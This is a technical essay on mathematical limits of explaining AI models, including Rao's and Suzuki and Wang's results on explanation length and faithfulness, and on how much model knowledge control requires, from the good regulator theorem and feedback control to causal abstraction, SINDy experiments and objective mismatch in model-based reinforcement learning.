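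A counting argument still proves the conclusion for the least regular functions. We can divide the ten-dimensional space into $4^{10}$ cubes (about a million) and place a cone 0.125 high in each, pointing either up or down. Any two different patterns of cones differ by 0.25 somewhere, so no explanation can be within 0.1 of both. Each of the $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ patterns therefore needs its own explanation, and most of these explanations must be about a million bits long.

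A local explanation covers only the inputs near a particular case. If all these inputs lie within $\delta/L$ of that case, the output can't change by more than $\delta$, so a single number is a good enough explanation. Rao claims that local explanations stay short in larger neighbourhoods too, because their length grows only with the logarithm of the radius. But the proof divides the neighbourhood into parts and doesn't count the bits needed to store the output for each one. The proof works only for very small neighbourhoods, where the explanation is short partly because it leaves so much out. For example, knowing that the output stays near 0.7 doesn't help a person work out which input to change to raise it.

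### Errors on inputs that never occur

A simple explanation that must be wrong on some inputs may be wrong only on inputs that never occur in practice. *The Explainability Trilemma*, a newsletter article on Rao's paper, gives the example of a model that classifies retinal scans. The model might behave in complicated ways on combinations of measurements that no real eye could produce. A simple explanation could ignore this behaviour and still match the model on every scan a clinician will ever see. Its worst-case error over all possible inputs would then be large, but its average error over the inputs that occur would be zero.

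Rao's theorem about exact explanations covers all possible inputs. Rao extends it to average error and states that any explanation simpler than the model has an average error above zero, even if some inputs never occur. The switch system is a counterexample. If its first bit is always 0 in practice, the explanation "it always outputs no" is never wrong, even though the full system takes about 512 bits to describe.

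Rao's other results take into account which inputs actually occur. If a model takes 1,000 inputs but the real data lie close to a 10-dimensional surface, the number of cubes in the list grows with the 10th power of $1/\delta$ instead of the 1,000th. This makes the list far shorter, though it can still have trillions of entries.

However, this escape works only while the mix of inputs stays the same. Suppose the first bit of the switch system starts being 1 in a fifth of cases. The explanation "it always says no" is now wrong about a tenth of the time, though neither the system nor the explanation has changed. An adversary who knows the table and can choose the inputs could make it wrong every time. *The Explainability Trilemma* lists new groups of patients and new sensors as other possible causes of such a shift. It recommends that anyone who relies on an explanation write down which inputs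 they expect and watch for changes.

The difference between the two kinds of error also matters for Rao's argument that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible explanation error. If a model is more complex than a person can take in, then by the earlier theorem any explanation a person can understand must differ from the model on some input. Regulators therefore have to restrict the models, tolerate errors or give up on understandable explanations.

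This follows only if "negligible" means no errors on any input. Rao states that the error becomes too large to neglect as models grow more complex, but the bound in the proof is the smallest possible change in a single output, which does not necessarily grow with complexity. For a model that answers yes or no, the worst-case error is the same whether the explanation is wrong once in a trillion inputs or half the time. So the theorem does not rule out legal duties that require only enough transparency to use a system properly. It supports Rao's more modest advice that rules should state how complex an explanation may be, how much error is acceptable and which inputs matter for the purpose.

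### The length of a completely faithful explanation

Rao's theorems apply to any model, good or bad. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add the model's performance. They consider an AI system that assigns a probability to each possible output, as a language model does, and prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 Q(Y \mid X)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[L|e_X| + 2\log_2(L|e_X| + 1)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[C(Y \mid X)\big] + c$$

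The averages are over inputs $X$ and the right outputs $Y$ for them. The terms have these meanings:

- $Q(Y \mid X)$ is the probability that the AI assigns to the right output. The first term is the expected log-perplexity, which is low when the AI performs well.
- $e_X$ is a completely faithful explanation of what the AI does on input $X$. A fixed program must be able to calculate the AI's probability for every possible output from it, as precisely as anyone likes.
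- $|e_X|$ is the number of characters in that explanation and $L$ is the number of bits per character, which is 7 for plain English text. The logarithm after it is a small correction.
- $C(Y \mid X)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the right output when given the input. Its average measures how complex the AI's task is.
- $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the AI, the input or the output.

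A completely faithful explanation provides the AI's probabilities. A standard coding method can use them to specify any output in about $-\log_2 Q$ bits, where $Q$ is the probability the AI gives that output. The explanation and the code for the right output are together enough to build a program that produces it, so their total length can't be much less than that of the shortest such program.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that four conditions can't all hold together: the task is complex, the AI performs well, people can interpret the explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful. They assume that people can interpret an explanation only if it is short. Since nobody wants to give up the first three conditions, they recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for its use. Their other option is to replace the AI with a simpler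 surrogate model that people can describe exactly, though it may perform worse. The size of any loss in performance, known as the price of interpretability, is an empirical question.

For a single answer, the inequality never requires an explanation longer than the answer itself, apart from the small terms. A program can always print the answer directly, so $C(Y \mid X)$ can't be much more than the answer's length in bits. At 4.6 characters per word, the average that Suzuki and Wang use, a 200-word answer has 920 characters, or 6,440 bits, and takes less than a minute to read.

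A realistic requirement would be even lower. Suppose the shortest program for the answer has 1,840 bits, or 2 bits per character, and the AI gives the answer a probability of $2^{-1000}$, or about 1.1 bits per character. The explanation must then supply the remaining 840 bits, or about 120 characters, roughly one sentence.

The inequality's constant is negative and may remove even this requirement. In Suzuki and Wang's proof, the constant includes three times the length of the program that interprets explanations. If that program is longer than 280 bits, or 40 characters, the inequality requires nothing for this answer. A tighter proof might subtract the program's length only once, which would raise the threshold to 840 bits, but a program that can interpret explanations in English would surely be longer than that.

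The requirement may vanish for a deeper reason. As Grünwald and Vitányi explain, if a computer can calculate the probabilities of the data, the average Kolmogorov complexity roughly equals the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the data are. The expected log-perplexity of any AI is at least the entropy, so the first term satisfies the inequality almost by itself, even with no explanation. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge this and reply with a case in which the entropy is zero but the right output is a long string with no pattern.

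If an AI has memorised 1,000 random digits and recites them with certainty, its log-perplexity is zero, so a faithful explanation needs about 3,300 bits, ignoring the small terms. But "it recites this list", followed by the list, is a perfectly clear explanation. The inequality requires the longest explanations when the AI has to know arbitrary facts, and an explanation that simply repeats those facts satisfies it.

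### One answer or the whole system

Suzuki and Wang's inequality allows a separate explanation for each input. They point out that an explanation of the whole system must, up to a constant, be at least as long as the shortest explanation of any single answer. It can need to be far longer. If an AI has memorised 1,000 lists of 1,000 random digits, one for each question, explaining any one answer takes about 3,300 bits, but explaining the whole system takes about 3.3 million because the explanation must contain every list. The inequality does not capture this difference because it averages over the inputs instead of adding them up.

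A model's code and its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, are a completely faithful explanation of it. Suzuki and Wang calculate that even a small language model with 7 billion parameters takes up 28 billion bits at 4 bits per parameter. A person reading day and night at 238 words a minute would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the model would take seven years. Nobody knows how much shorter the shortest faithful explanation would be.

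A short explanation of a single answer may still be faithful. These proofs are a much more serious obstacle for someone who wants to know how the system will behave on every new input, and that person may have to accept errors.

### Whether shorter explanations are easier to understand

All of these results are about length. Rao describes Kolmogorov complexity as the least mental effort needed to understand a function, while Suzuki and Wang claim only that a very long explanation can't be interpretable. They argue that any regular text, such as "01" repeated a million times, has a short equivalent, so if no short explanation exists, neither does a long, regular one that might be easy to follow.

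But a text can be well organised without being repetitive. A dictionary is long and full of arbitrary facts, yet people can use it without reading all of it. Similarly, anyone with a table of a random function's 1,024 outputs can predict the output for any input by finding the right row, and can say what changing an entry would do. The table therefore passes the practical test of comprehensibility, even though Rao calls such functions inherently unexplainable. This works only because the table is small, since a function of 100 bits would need $2^{100}$ rows.

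A short program can also be hard to understand. A few pages of code can define a perfect chess player, which tries every possible continuation to the end of the game and then chooses a move that guarantees the best result. Nobody could run this program to the end or predict its moves. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so by Rao's measure the program is an interpretable and error-free explanation of a player better than any human. Suzuki and Wang list the omission of running time as a limitation of their own result.

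A limit on length is therefore a limit on comprehensibility only when a person has to take in the whole explanation at once.

### What the theorems leave out about control

Neither Rao's theorems nor Suzuki and Wang's inequality contains a term for control, meaning a person's ability to use an explanation to steer a system or correct a model. These results therefore can't show that control conflicts with shortness or faithfulness.

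An exact description of the switch system takes about 512 bits, but a person who can set its inputs and wants a "no" only needs to know that the first bit should be 0. To get a "yes", they need one input that produces it, which takes 10 bits to write down. Correcting the system may be harder, because finding a wrong entry in the table might require checking all 512 against the right answers, which even an exact description of the system would not supply.

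## Mathematical results on how good a model control requires

Steering the switch system took far less knowledge than describing it exactly. Control theorists and AI researchers have proved several general results about how much knowledge control requires. Some of these results link good control to a faithful model, but under assumptions that many working controllers don't meet.

### Requisite variety

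The law of requisite variety, due to the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, relates how well a regulator can control a system to how many different actions it has. Suppose a system can suffer $d$ different disturbances, the regulator has $r$ different actions, and under any one action, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then no regulator can reduce the number of possible outcomes below $d/r$. With 12 disturbances and 3 actions, the regulator must use at least one action for 4 or more disturbances, which lead to as many different outcomes. Holding the outcome constant would take 12 actions.

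Like Kalman's test, the law is mainly about the available inputs, since a regulator with 12 actions can still pick the wrong ones. A regulator also needs to be able to tell disturbances apart to respond to them differently. If it can only sort the 12 disturbances into 3 kinds, and always responds to the same kind in the same way, it will use at most 3 of its actions. The assumption about outcomes matters too. For example, thick walls even out small changes in the weather, so a heating system needs fewer settings than there are outdoor temperatures.

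### The good regulator theorem

Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* summarizes the theorem in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970) as follows: a regulator needs enough variety and must also be, or contain, a simplified copy of the system. Conant and Ashby wrote that their theorem changed model-making "from optional to compulsory", and they applied it to the brain.

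In their set-up, the system is in some state $S$ with known probabilities, the regulator responds to that state with an action $R$, and the two together determine an outcome $Z$. The best regulators are those that make the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising its entropy:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

Suppose a regulator responds to the same state in two ways, which lead to different outcomes. If it always chose the action that leads to the more likely outcome, the outcome probabilities would become more unequal and the entropy would fall. The best regulator therefore never produces different outcomes from the same state. It might still choose at random between two actions with the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby regarded that as unnecessary complexity. The simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state, so $R = h(S)$ for some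 function $h$.

The proof establishes only this, and $h$ can be a constant. For example, a valve that is always shut keeps the flow through a pipe at zero, however much the water pressure varies. The entropy is also zero, so the valve is a perfect regulator by this definition, though its position contains no information about the pressure. The forum post *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* makes this objection and also gives the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F. This counts as good regulation because entropy depends only on how consistent the outcome is, not on whether anyone wants it.

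Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, defend the slogan that a good regulator must have a model by changing what counts as having one. They show that whenever a regulator keeps a deterministic, discrete-time system within a desired range, an observer can interpret the regulator's internal states as consistently updated beliefs about the environment. But those beliefs may be trivial. An observer could interpret the shut valve, for instance, as believing only that the pressure might be anything. The result therefore applies to every such regulator, but it gives an engineer no reason to build a detailed model.

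### What a bit of information is worth

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much a controller gains by observing its target:

$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C)$$

Here $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the largest reduction in the entropy of the system's state that a controller can achieve without observing the state, and $\Delta H_{\text{closed}}$ is the reduction it achieves when it can observe the state. $I(X;C)$ is the number of bits of information the controller has about the state $X$. Each bit therefore allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction. The theorem assumes that the state has a probability distribution and covers a single round of observing and acting, but it does not require the system to be linear.

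Their example is a system that is in state 0 or 1 and a controller that can either leave it alone or flip it. If the states are equally likely, acting without reading the state leaves the entropy at 1 bit. A controller that reads the state correctly can flip every 1, so the system always ends at 0. If the reading is wrong 10% of the time, it supplies about 0.53 bits of information. The system then ends at 0 in 90% of cases, which leaves about 0.47 bits of entropy, so the reduction is exactly the most the limit allows. If the controller had an action that set the state to 0 whatever it was before, it would need no information about the state.

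Controlling a chaotic system requires a steady supply of information. If small differences double at every step and the controller's actions cannot stop the doubling, the controller needs at least one bit per step to keep the state within a fixed range.

These bits describe the system's current state, but a model also has to capture how the system responds to actions. Suppose the controller in the example reads the state perfectly but confuses its two actions. It flips every 0 and leaves every 1 alone, so the system always ends at 1 instead of 0. The entropy still falls by a full bit. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that control requires more than limiting entropy. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended Touchette and Lloyd's analysis to more general cost functions.

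### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) criticises Conant and Ashby's proof and proves a result much closer to their slogan. It defines a world model as an estimate of the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The term has other uses, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment.

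The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, fixed probabilities and at least two actions, in which the agent can see the full state and get from any state to any other. The agent doesn't act at random. It can pursue any goal made up of as many as $n$ sub-goals, and its chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Anyone who can give it goals and watch its choices can then estimate every $P$ with an error of at most

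$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method is to have the agent bet on how often an action works. Suppose the action works 30% of the time and the agent will try it 100 times. With its first move, the agent commits to one of two goals, either that the action works at most $k$ times or that it works more than $k$ times. An ideal agent picks "more than $k$" when $k$ is 29 or lower and "at most $k$" when $k$ is 30 or higher, so the value of $k$ at which it switches reveals the 30% success rate.

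With $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error for an event with a probability of 0.5 is at most 0.075. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the bound is 0.015, which is larger than the probability. An agent can therefore meet the standard without learning about rare events.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to pursue longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that randomise, provided $\delta$ is below one half, and to agents that see only part of the state.

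The result requires an agent with many goals that take several steps. If an agent pursues only goals for the next step, the probabilities can't be recovered from its choices, which show at most which action is better. The theorem doesn't apply to a thermostat either, because it has only one goal. A faithful model extracted this way need not be comprehensible. Even the small test environment has a table of 2,000 probabilities, though many are zero.

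### Feedback with a crude model

Richens and colleagues were responding to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed that the world is its own best model. Brooks's idea works well for a controller with a single, narrow goal, because the controller can measure the result of an action instead of predicting it.

Suppose a device multiplies its input by a gain of 1.5, but the model has a gain of 1. Someone who wants an output of 1 and relies on the model alone will set the input to 1 and get 1.5, an overshoot of 50%.

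With feedback, the controller measures the output $y$ and sets the input to $K$ times the gap between $y$ and the target $t$. The output is then $y = gK(t - y)$, which gives

$$y = \frac{gK}{1 + gK}\,t$$

If $K = 50$, the output is $75/76$ of the target, or about 0.987. It would have been $50/51$, or about 0.980, if the model had been right. The error that caused a 50% overshoot without feedback changes the output by less than one percentage point with it.

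The controller still has to use the correct sign for the device's gain. If the true gain were $-1.5$, a higher input would lower the output, and every correction would widen the gap.

The crude model, though badly wrong, can also improve on feedback alone. If the controller adds the input calculated from the model to the feedback correction, the output is $g(1+K)/(1+gK) \approx 1.007$ times the target. This halves the error, from 1.3% to 0.7%.

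Conant and Ashby called feedback "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because something has to go wrong before the regulator responds. In their example, nerves in a cow's skin detect cold weather and trigger a response before its blood cools, while a centre in the brain that reacts to blood temperature serves as a reserve. Acting in advance can in principle prevent the error entirely, but it requires some model of what the cold will do.

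Feedback may be good enough, though, and it requires much less knowledge. As a reader points out in the comments on *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a thermostat senses the room's temperature, not the weather. It would work just as well if someone installed a heater with twice the power. A controller without a thermometer in the room would need to know about everything that affects the temperature, including the heater, the walls and the people inside.

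### Where feedback fails

Feedback works less well when measurements arrive late. Suppose the controller now reads the device once a minute and adds the missing amount to the input each time, which would be the right correction if the gain were 1. From an initial input of 1, the output goes to 1.5, 0.75, 1.125 and 0.94, and settles on the target. If every reading is delayed by another minute, the same rule produces swings that grow by about 22% a minute. Adding only half of the missing amount makes the swings shrink by about 13% a minute, so smaller corrections let the controller reach the target despite the delay. A better model would help it predict the effects of corrections it has already made.

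Instability limits how cautiously a controller can act. In the earlier example of a stick balanced on a palm, a small lean grows faster if the stick is shorter. If a person takes 0.2 seconds to react, the lean of a one-metre stick nearly doubles before the hand moves, while the lean of a ten-centimetre pencil grows sevenfold. Both the stick and the pencil pass Kalman's test, which doesn't account for reaction time.

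Feedback also works only if the controller can try again after an error. If the device burns out at any output above 1.2, the first reading comes too late. Only a model that put the gain at 1.25 or more would have prevented the damage. Similarly, an engineer can't adjust a dam by trial and error for a flood that comes once a century. Richens and colleagues' theorem is of little help in these cases. It assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible actions, and its bound is weakest relative to an event's probability when the event is rare.

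### Models with fewer parts

Where control does need a model, the model can often be much smaller than the target. Balanced truncation is a method for shrinking stable linear models. It ranks combinations of the state variables by how easily the inputs move them and how strongly they affect the outputs. Each combination gets a score $\sigma_i$, called a Hankel singular value, and the modeller drops those with low scores. If $G$ is the full model and $G_r$ keeps $r$ combinations, then

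$$\lVert G - G_r \rVert_\infty \le 2\sum_{i>r}\sigma_i$$

The left-hand side is the largest possible ratio of the output error's size to the input's size, where a signal's size is the square root of its squared value summed over time. The modeller can therefore work out how much accuracy a model could lose before simplifying it.

Consider a system with a slow part and a part that reacts 100 times faster:

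$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 + u, \qquad \dot x_2 = -100x_2 + u, \qquad y = x_1 + x_2$$

Its two scores are about 0.500 and 0.0048. Dropping the second combination halves the number of variables and causes an error of at most 0.0096, compared with an output of 1.01 for a steady input of 1. Strong feedback can amplify this error, so whether it is small enough depends on the controller. For a proportional controller like the one above, a standard stability condition guarantees that feedback designed on the smaller model will also be stable on the full one if $K$ is below about 104. For larger $K$, the feedback might still be stable on the full model, but the error bound no longer guarantees it.

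Other models have many parameters but make predictions that depend strongly on only a few combinations of them. Researchers call these models sloppy. Take a quantity that decays through two processes:

$$y(t) = e^{-k_1 t} + e^{-k_2 t}$$

If both rates start at 1, raising both to 1.2 changes the curve by up to 0.134. Moving one to 0.8 and the other to 1.2 changes it by at most 0.022, because the effects of the two changes largely cancel. Data on $y$ therefore determine the sum of the rates much better than the difference between them, and a modeller who only wants to predict $y$ can treat the rates as equal. The frog-embryo model showed similar compensation between its production and breakdown rates.

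A combination of parameters that hardly affects prediction, such as the difference between these two rates, can still affect control. If a drug stops the first process, only $k_2$ affects the rest of the curve. A model that assumes both rates are 1, when they are really 0.8 and 1.2, would then be wrong by up to 0.067, three times the earlier error.

### Coarse descriptions of unpredictable systems

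The physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured that some cellular automata cannot be predicted much faster than by running them step by step. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all change at once according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is 0 or 1 and its next value depends on itself and its two neighbours, which allows 256 rules. The irregular patterns that some of these rules produce led Wolfram to his conjecture.

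Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for simpler rules that describe these automata on a larger scale. They grouped the cells into blocks of $N$ and used a function $C$ to give each block a single value. For an original rule $f_A$ and a coarse rule $f_B$, they required that

$$C\big(f_A^N(a)\big) = f_B\big(C(a)\big)$$

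for every starting pattern $a$. Running the original for $N$ steps and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying first and running the coarse rule for one step. They found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules.

Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and gave a block the value 1 only if all three cells were 1. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a block stays at 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. Rule 128 predicts exactly how solid stretches of ones shrink from their edges, but not the rest of the pattern.

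Some of the coarse versions are nearly useless, so the 240 successes do not show that 240 rules have a useful summary. Rule 110 can carry out any computation. The sequence 01010 can appear only in its starting pattern, because the rule never generates it. Giving that sequence the value 1 and every other block of five cells the value 0 produces a coarse rule in which everything becomes 0 after one step. This description is perfectly faithful but leaves out everything that makes rule 110 interesting.

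Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, suggests why coarse versions are so common. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the 256 rules have a coarse version with two values. A block of two cells has four possible values, but among random rules for cells with four values, only about one in 16 million has such a coarse version. The rules for blocks are far from random because each follows from the original rule's table of eight bits. Counting arguments about random functions don't account for this kind of regularity.

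The coarse rule also still works after some interventions, because the condition holds for every starting pattern. Someone can stop the automaton, change some cells and treat the result as a new starting pattern. Changing one cell in rule 146 can make the detailed patterns diverge without limit, but the coarse prediction stays the same if no block's value changes. A person who only wants to control the solid stretches can ignore the other details.

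### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction extends this test to models of cause and effect. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, start with a detailed model, a function $\tau$ that turns its variables into simpler ones, and a function $\omega$ that matches each intervention $i$ on the detailed model with one on the simple model. The simple model is acceptable if

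$$\tau\big(\text{detailed model after } i\big) = \text{simple model after } \omega(i)$$

for every intervention on an agreed list. Where there is chance involved, the two sides must have the same probabilities. Intervening and then simplifying has to give the same result as simplifying and then intervening. When this holds, a person loses no control by using the simple model, as long as they keep to those interventions and care only about the outcomes it describes.

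One of their examples has three variables: two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, and heart disease. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as the cause of heart disease, and experiments with different diets gave conflicting results. The later consensus was that LDL raises the risk and HDL lowers it. To illustrate with invented units, let

$$\text{risk} = \text{LDL} - \text{HDL}$$

and start with LDL at 3 and HDL at 2, which gives a total of 5 and a risk of 1.

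| Intervention | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Diet that raises LDL | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Diet that raises HDL | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

Both diets raise total cholesterol to 6, but one doubles the risk and the other removes it. A model that contains only the total must make the same prediction for both, so it fails the test. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) returns to this example and argues that neither "total cholesterol causes heart disease" nor the reverse is a valid model, even though the two are correlated.

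The problem is the choice of summary, not the number of variables. A model that keeps only the difference between LDL and HDL is just as small, and it predicts the right risk for both diets. Levins's sufficient parameters must likewise predict the right result for each intervention if they are to guide action.

Whether a model passes depends on the list of interventions as well as the summary. If every available diet changes LDL and leaves HDL at 2, the risk always equals the total minus 4, and the total-cholesterol model passes. A modeller could easily abuse the test by leaving out the interventions on which a model fails. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) proposes a stricter version of the test in which the summary determines which interventions are allowed. In the strong form described by *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), the simple model has to be right about every way of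 setting its variables.

Few simple models pass exactly, so researchers also measure how far they fall short. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) uses the largest error over the interventions considered. By this measure, the total-cholesterol model's best prediction for a total of 6 is a risk of 1, which is wrong by 1 whichever diet the patient follows. *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* (2023) lets the modeller give some interventions more weight. If nearly all patients follow the diet that raises LDL, a model that predicts a risk of 2 will have a low average error, but it will be wrong by 2 for anyone on the other diet.

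## Simulation experiments on prediction and control

Researchers who simulate a system know its exact equations, so they can measure how well a model predicts and controls the system. Kaiser, Kutz and Brunton (2017), in *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics for model predictive control*, came closest to comparing faithfulness, comprehensibility and controllability in one study. They modelled the same simulated systems with short equations, linear models and neural networks. They then used each model for model predictive control, in which a controller simulates the results of possible plans, takes the first action of the best one, and repeats this with new measurements.

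### How SINDy chooses an equation

The short equations came from a method called SINDy, for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics. It assumes that only a few terms drive the system, and finds them in five steps:

1. Record the system's state and the control input at successive times, and estimate how fast each variable is changing.
2. Make a library of candidate terms, such as each variable, its square and its product with the input.
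3. Use least squares to find the coefficients with which the whole library best reproduces the rates of change.
4. Delete every term whose coefficient is below a threshold.
5. Fit the remaining terms again, and repeat until no more terms drop out.

For example, a first fit to noisy data might give $\dot x = 0.03 + 1.95x - 0.98x^2 + 0.01x^3$. A threshold of 0.1 removes the constant and cubic terms, and refitting the remaining terms might give $\dot x = 2.00x - 1.00x^2$. The modeller tries several thresholds and looks for the point where removing more terms starts to raise the error.

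The choice of units can determine which terms a threshold removes. In the predator-prey system that Kaiser and colleagues used, the effect of predators on prey has a coefficient of 0.025, so a threshold of 0.1 would remove it. Counting both species in hundreds would raise the coefficient to 2.5. For a system whose coefficients differed greatly in size, Kaiser and colleagues rescaled the terms before fitting.

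### Results on four systems

| System | Variables | Aim of control | Training data | SINDy compared with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | 2 | Hold both populations steady | 1,000 measurements | Similar control, 37 times faster |
| Lorenz system (chaotic) | 3 | Hold the state at an unstable point | 10 time units | Similar control, longer forecasts, 21 times faster |
| F-8 aircraft | 3 | Follow a set angle of attack | 10,000 measurements (network: 250,000) | Better control |
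| HIV infection | 5 | Time drug treatment so that the immune system recovers | One course of 200 days (network: 32 courses) | SINDy succeeded, the network failed |

The researchers scored control with a penalty that adds up how far the system strays from its target and how much the controller intervenes. In the predator-prey system, SINDy had the lowest prediction error and the lowest penalty when trained on the full data. With noise-free data, it needed 14 measurements to beat the best linear model and the best network at control. When the noise was half as large as the normal variation in the populations, it needed about 200 measurements.

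SINDy's results with very little data somewhat overstate how well it would work in practice. For the Lorenz system, eight noisy measurements were enough for nearly optimal control, but the researchers trained 50 models, each with different random noise, and tested only the most predictive one. An engineer with one set of measurements could not make that selection.

The controllers also received noise-free measurements while running. *WSINDy for Model Predictive Control with Applications to Fusion, Drones, and Chaos* (López, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) added noise at this stage too. Noise is a particular problem for SINDy because the method has to estimate rates of change. If two readings taken 0.1 seconds apart can each be wrong by 0.01, the estimated rate can be wrong by 0.2 per second. WSINDy, a variant that averages over time instead of calculating rates, gave better predictions and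 lower values of the objective that the controller minimizes.

### Where the linear model was good enough

With fewer than about 14 measurements of the predator-prey system, SINDy did not have enough data to find the equations, so the linear model was the useful one. Kaiser and colleagues suggest using a linear model as a stopgap after a sudden change, such as damage to an aircraft. Linear models also scale better to many variables. A SINDy library of all products of up to three variables has 84 terms for six variables, but 176,851 for a hundred.

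The linear model could control even systems that it predicted badly, such as the Lorenz system, which it held at its target. *SINDy with Control* (Fasel, Kaiser and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result for a simulated epidemic in which the controller could restrict contact between people. SINDy predicted the epidemic perfectly, while the linear model's forecast diverged after 150 days. Both controllers still kept infections below the required 5% of the population, though the linear one had a higher cost function value. Each forecast had to cover only two weeks, and new measurements corrected the errors, as feedback generally does.

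But the basic linear model failed in the HIV test. A version that added powers and products of the variables also failed, because the treatment was well timed at first but later came at the wrong point, and infected cells multiplied again. A linear model that also included past measurements succeeded.

### Comprehensibility by assumption

Kaiser and colleagues called SINDy's equations interpretable because they have few terms, but did not ask anyone to predict a system's behaviour from its equations or to find a mistake in them.

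The HIV equation has 16 terms, chosen from 420 possibilities, and the network had 43 parameters, so the difference in size is not large. The equation's main advantage is that its terms have meanings, such as the rate at which infected cells infect healthy ones, whereas a network's parameters usually have none. But knowing what the terms mean may not be enough to predict what the system will do. The Lorenz equations, for example, have only eight terms, including the control input, and nobody can tell by reading them where the system will be after a long time.

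### The bend in the error curve

SINDy is a restricted form of symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits data. Other versions build formulas by combining variables and operations, often with an algorithm that imitates evolution. The modeller can plot the lowest error found at each formula length and look for a sharp bend, beyond which a longer formula barely reduces the error.

The prey equation from Kaiser and colleagues' study shows how this works:

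$$\dot x_1 = 0.5x_1 - 0.025x_1x_2$$

Here $x_1$ is the number of prey and $x_2$ the number of predators. Suppose a modeller knows the exact growth rate for every combination of 50, 100 or 150 prey with 10, 20 or 30 predators. The library has six terms: a constant, $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_1^2$, $x_1x_2$ and $x_2^2$. López and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises the sum of the relative error and the share of the library kept.

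| Terms kept | Lowest error | Share of library | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 85% | 0.17 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 0% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The bend is at two terms, where the formula is exactly right. The best one-term formula uses $x_2^2$, which is not in the true equation, so a formula that is too short can mislead people about the mechanism as well as predict badly.

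The bend is so sharp that the frontier between shortness and faithfulness nearly has a corner. Levins thought the region of possible models was unlikely to have one, but here the two-term formula is close to the best on both counts. Longer formulas are off the frontier because they are no more accurate. There is still a Levins trade-off, because shorter formulas are less accurate, but few people would want them. With noisy data, cutting extra terms can improve predictions, because those terms fit the noise.

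The curve of error against number of terms does not always have a bend. If each added term halved the error, there would be no natural place to stop. Selecting by López and colleagues' score would then give three terms from a library of ten candidates but four from a library of twenty, even if the ten extra candidates were useless. The modeller would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter formula.

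### Objective mismatch

The linear model showed that poor predictions can be good enough for control. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) studied the reverse problem, in which better predictions do not lead to better control. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to choose actions that earn reward. The agent usually trains the model to give a high likelihood to what happens next, without considering which predictions affect its choices. Lambert and colleagues used the term "objective mismatch" for this difference between training the model for likelihood and using it to earn reward.

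They trained 1,000 models of a simulated cart that has to balance a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot called the half cheetah. They then calculated the correlation between the models' likelihoods and the rewards they earned. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together in a perfect linear relation, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relation.

| Data | Cart and pole | Half cheetah |
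|---|---|---|
| Runs by an expert controller | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Runs from an agent that was learning | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Samples from all possible states | −0.06 | 0.19 |

For the cart, likelihood was a reasonable guide to reward on the states that a good controller visits, but not on the full range of states. The half cheetah did not follow this pattern. Some of its expert-data models earned very little reward because the robot got into a position early on that it could not recover from.

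The researchers also searched for a model that would predict well and control badly. They started with a cart model that earned a reward of 176, close to the maximum of about 180, and changed only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. This proves that high likelihood does not guarantee good control, but the researchers were looking for such a model, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one.

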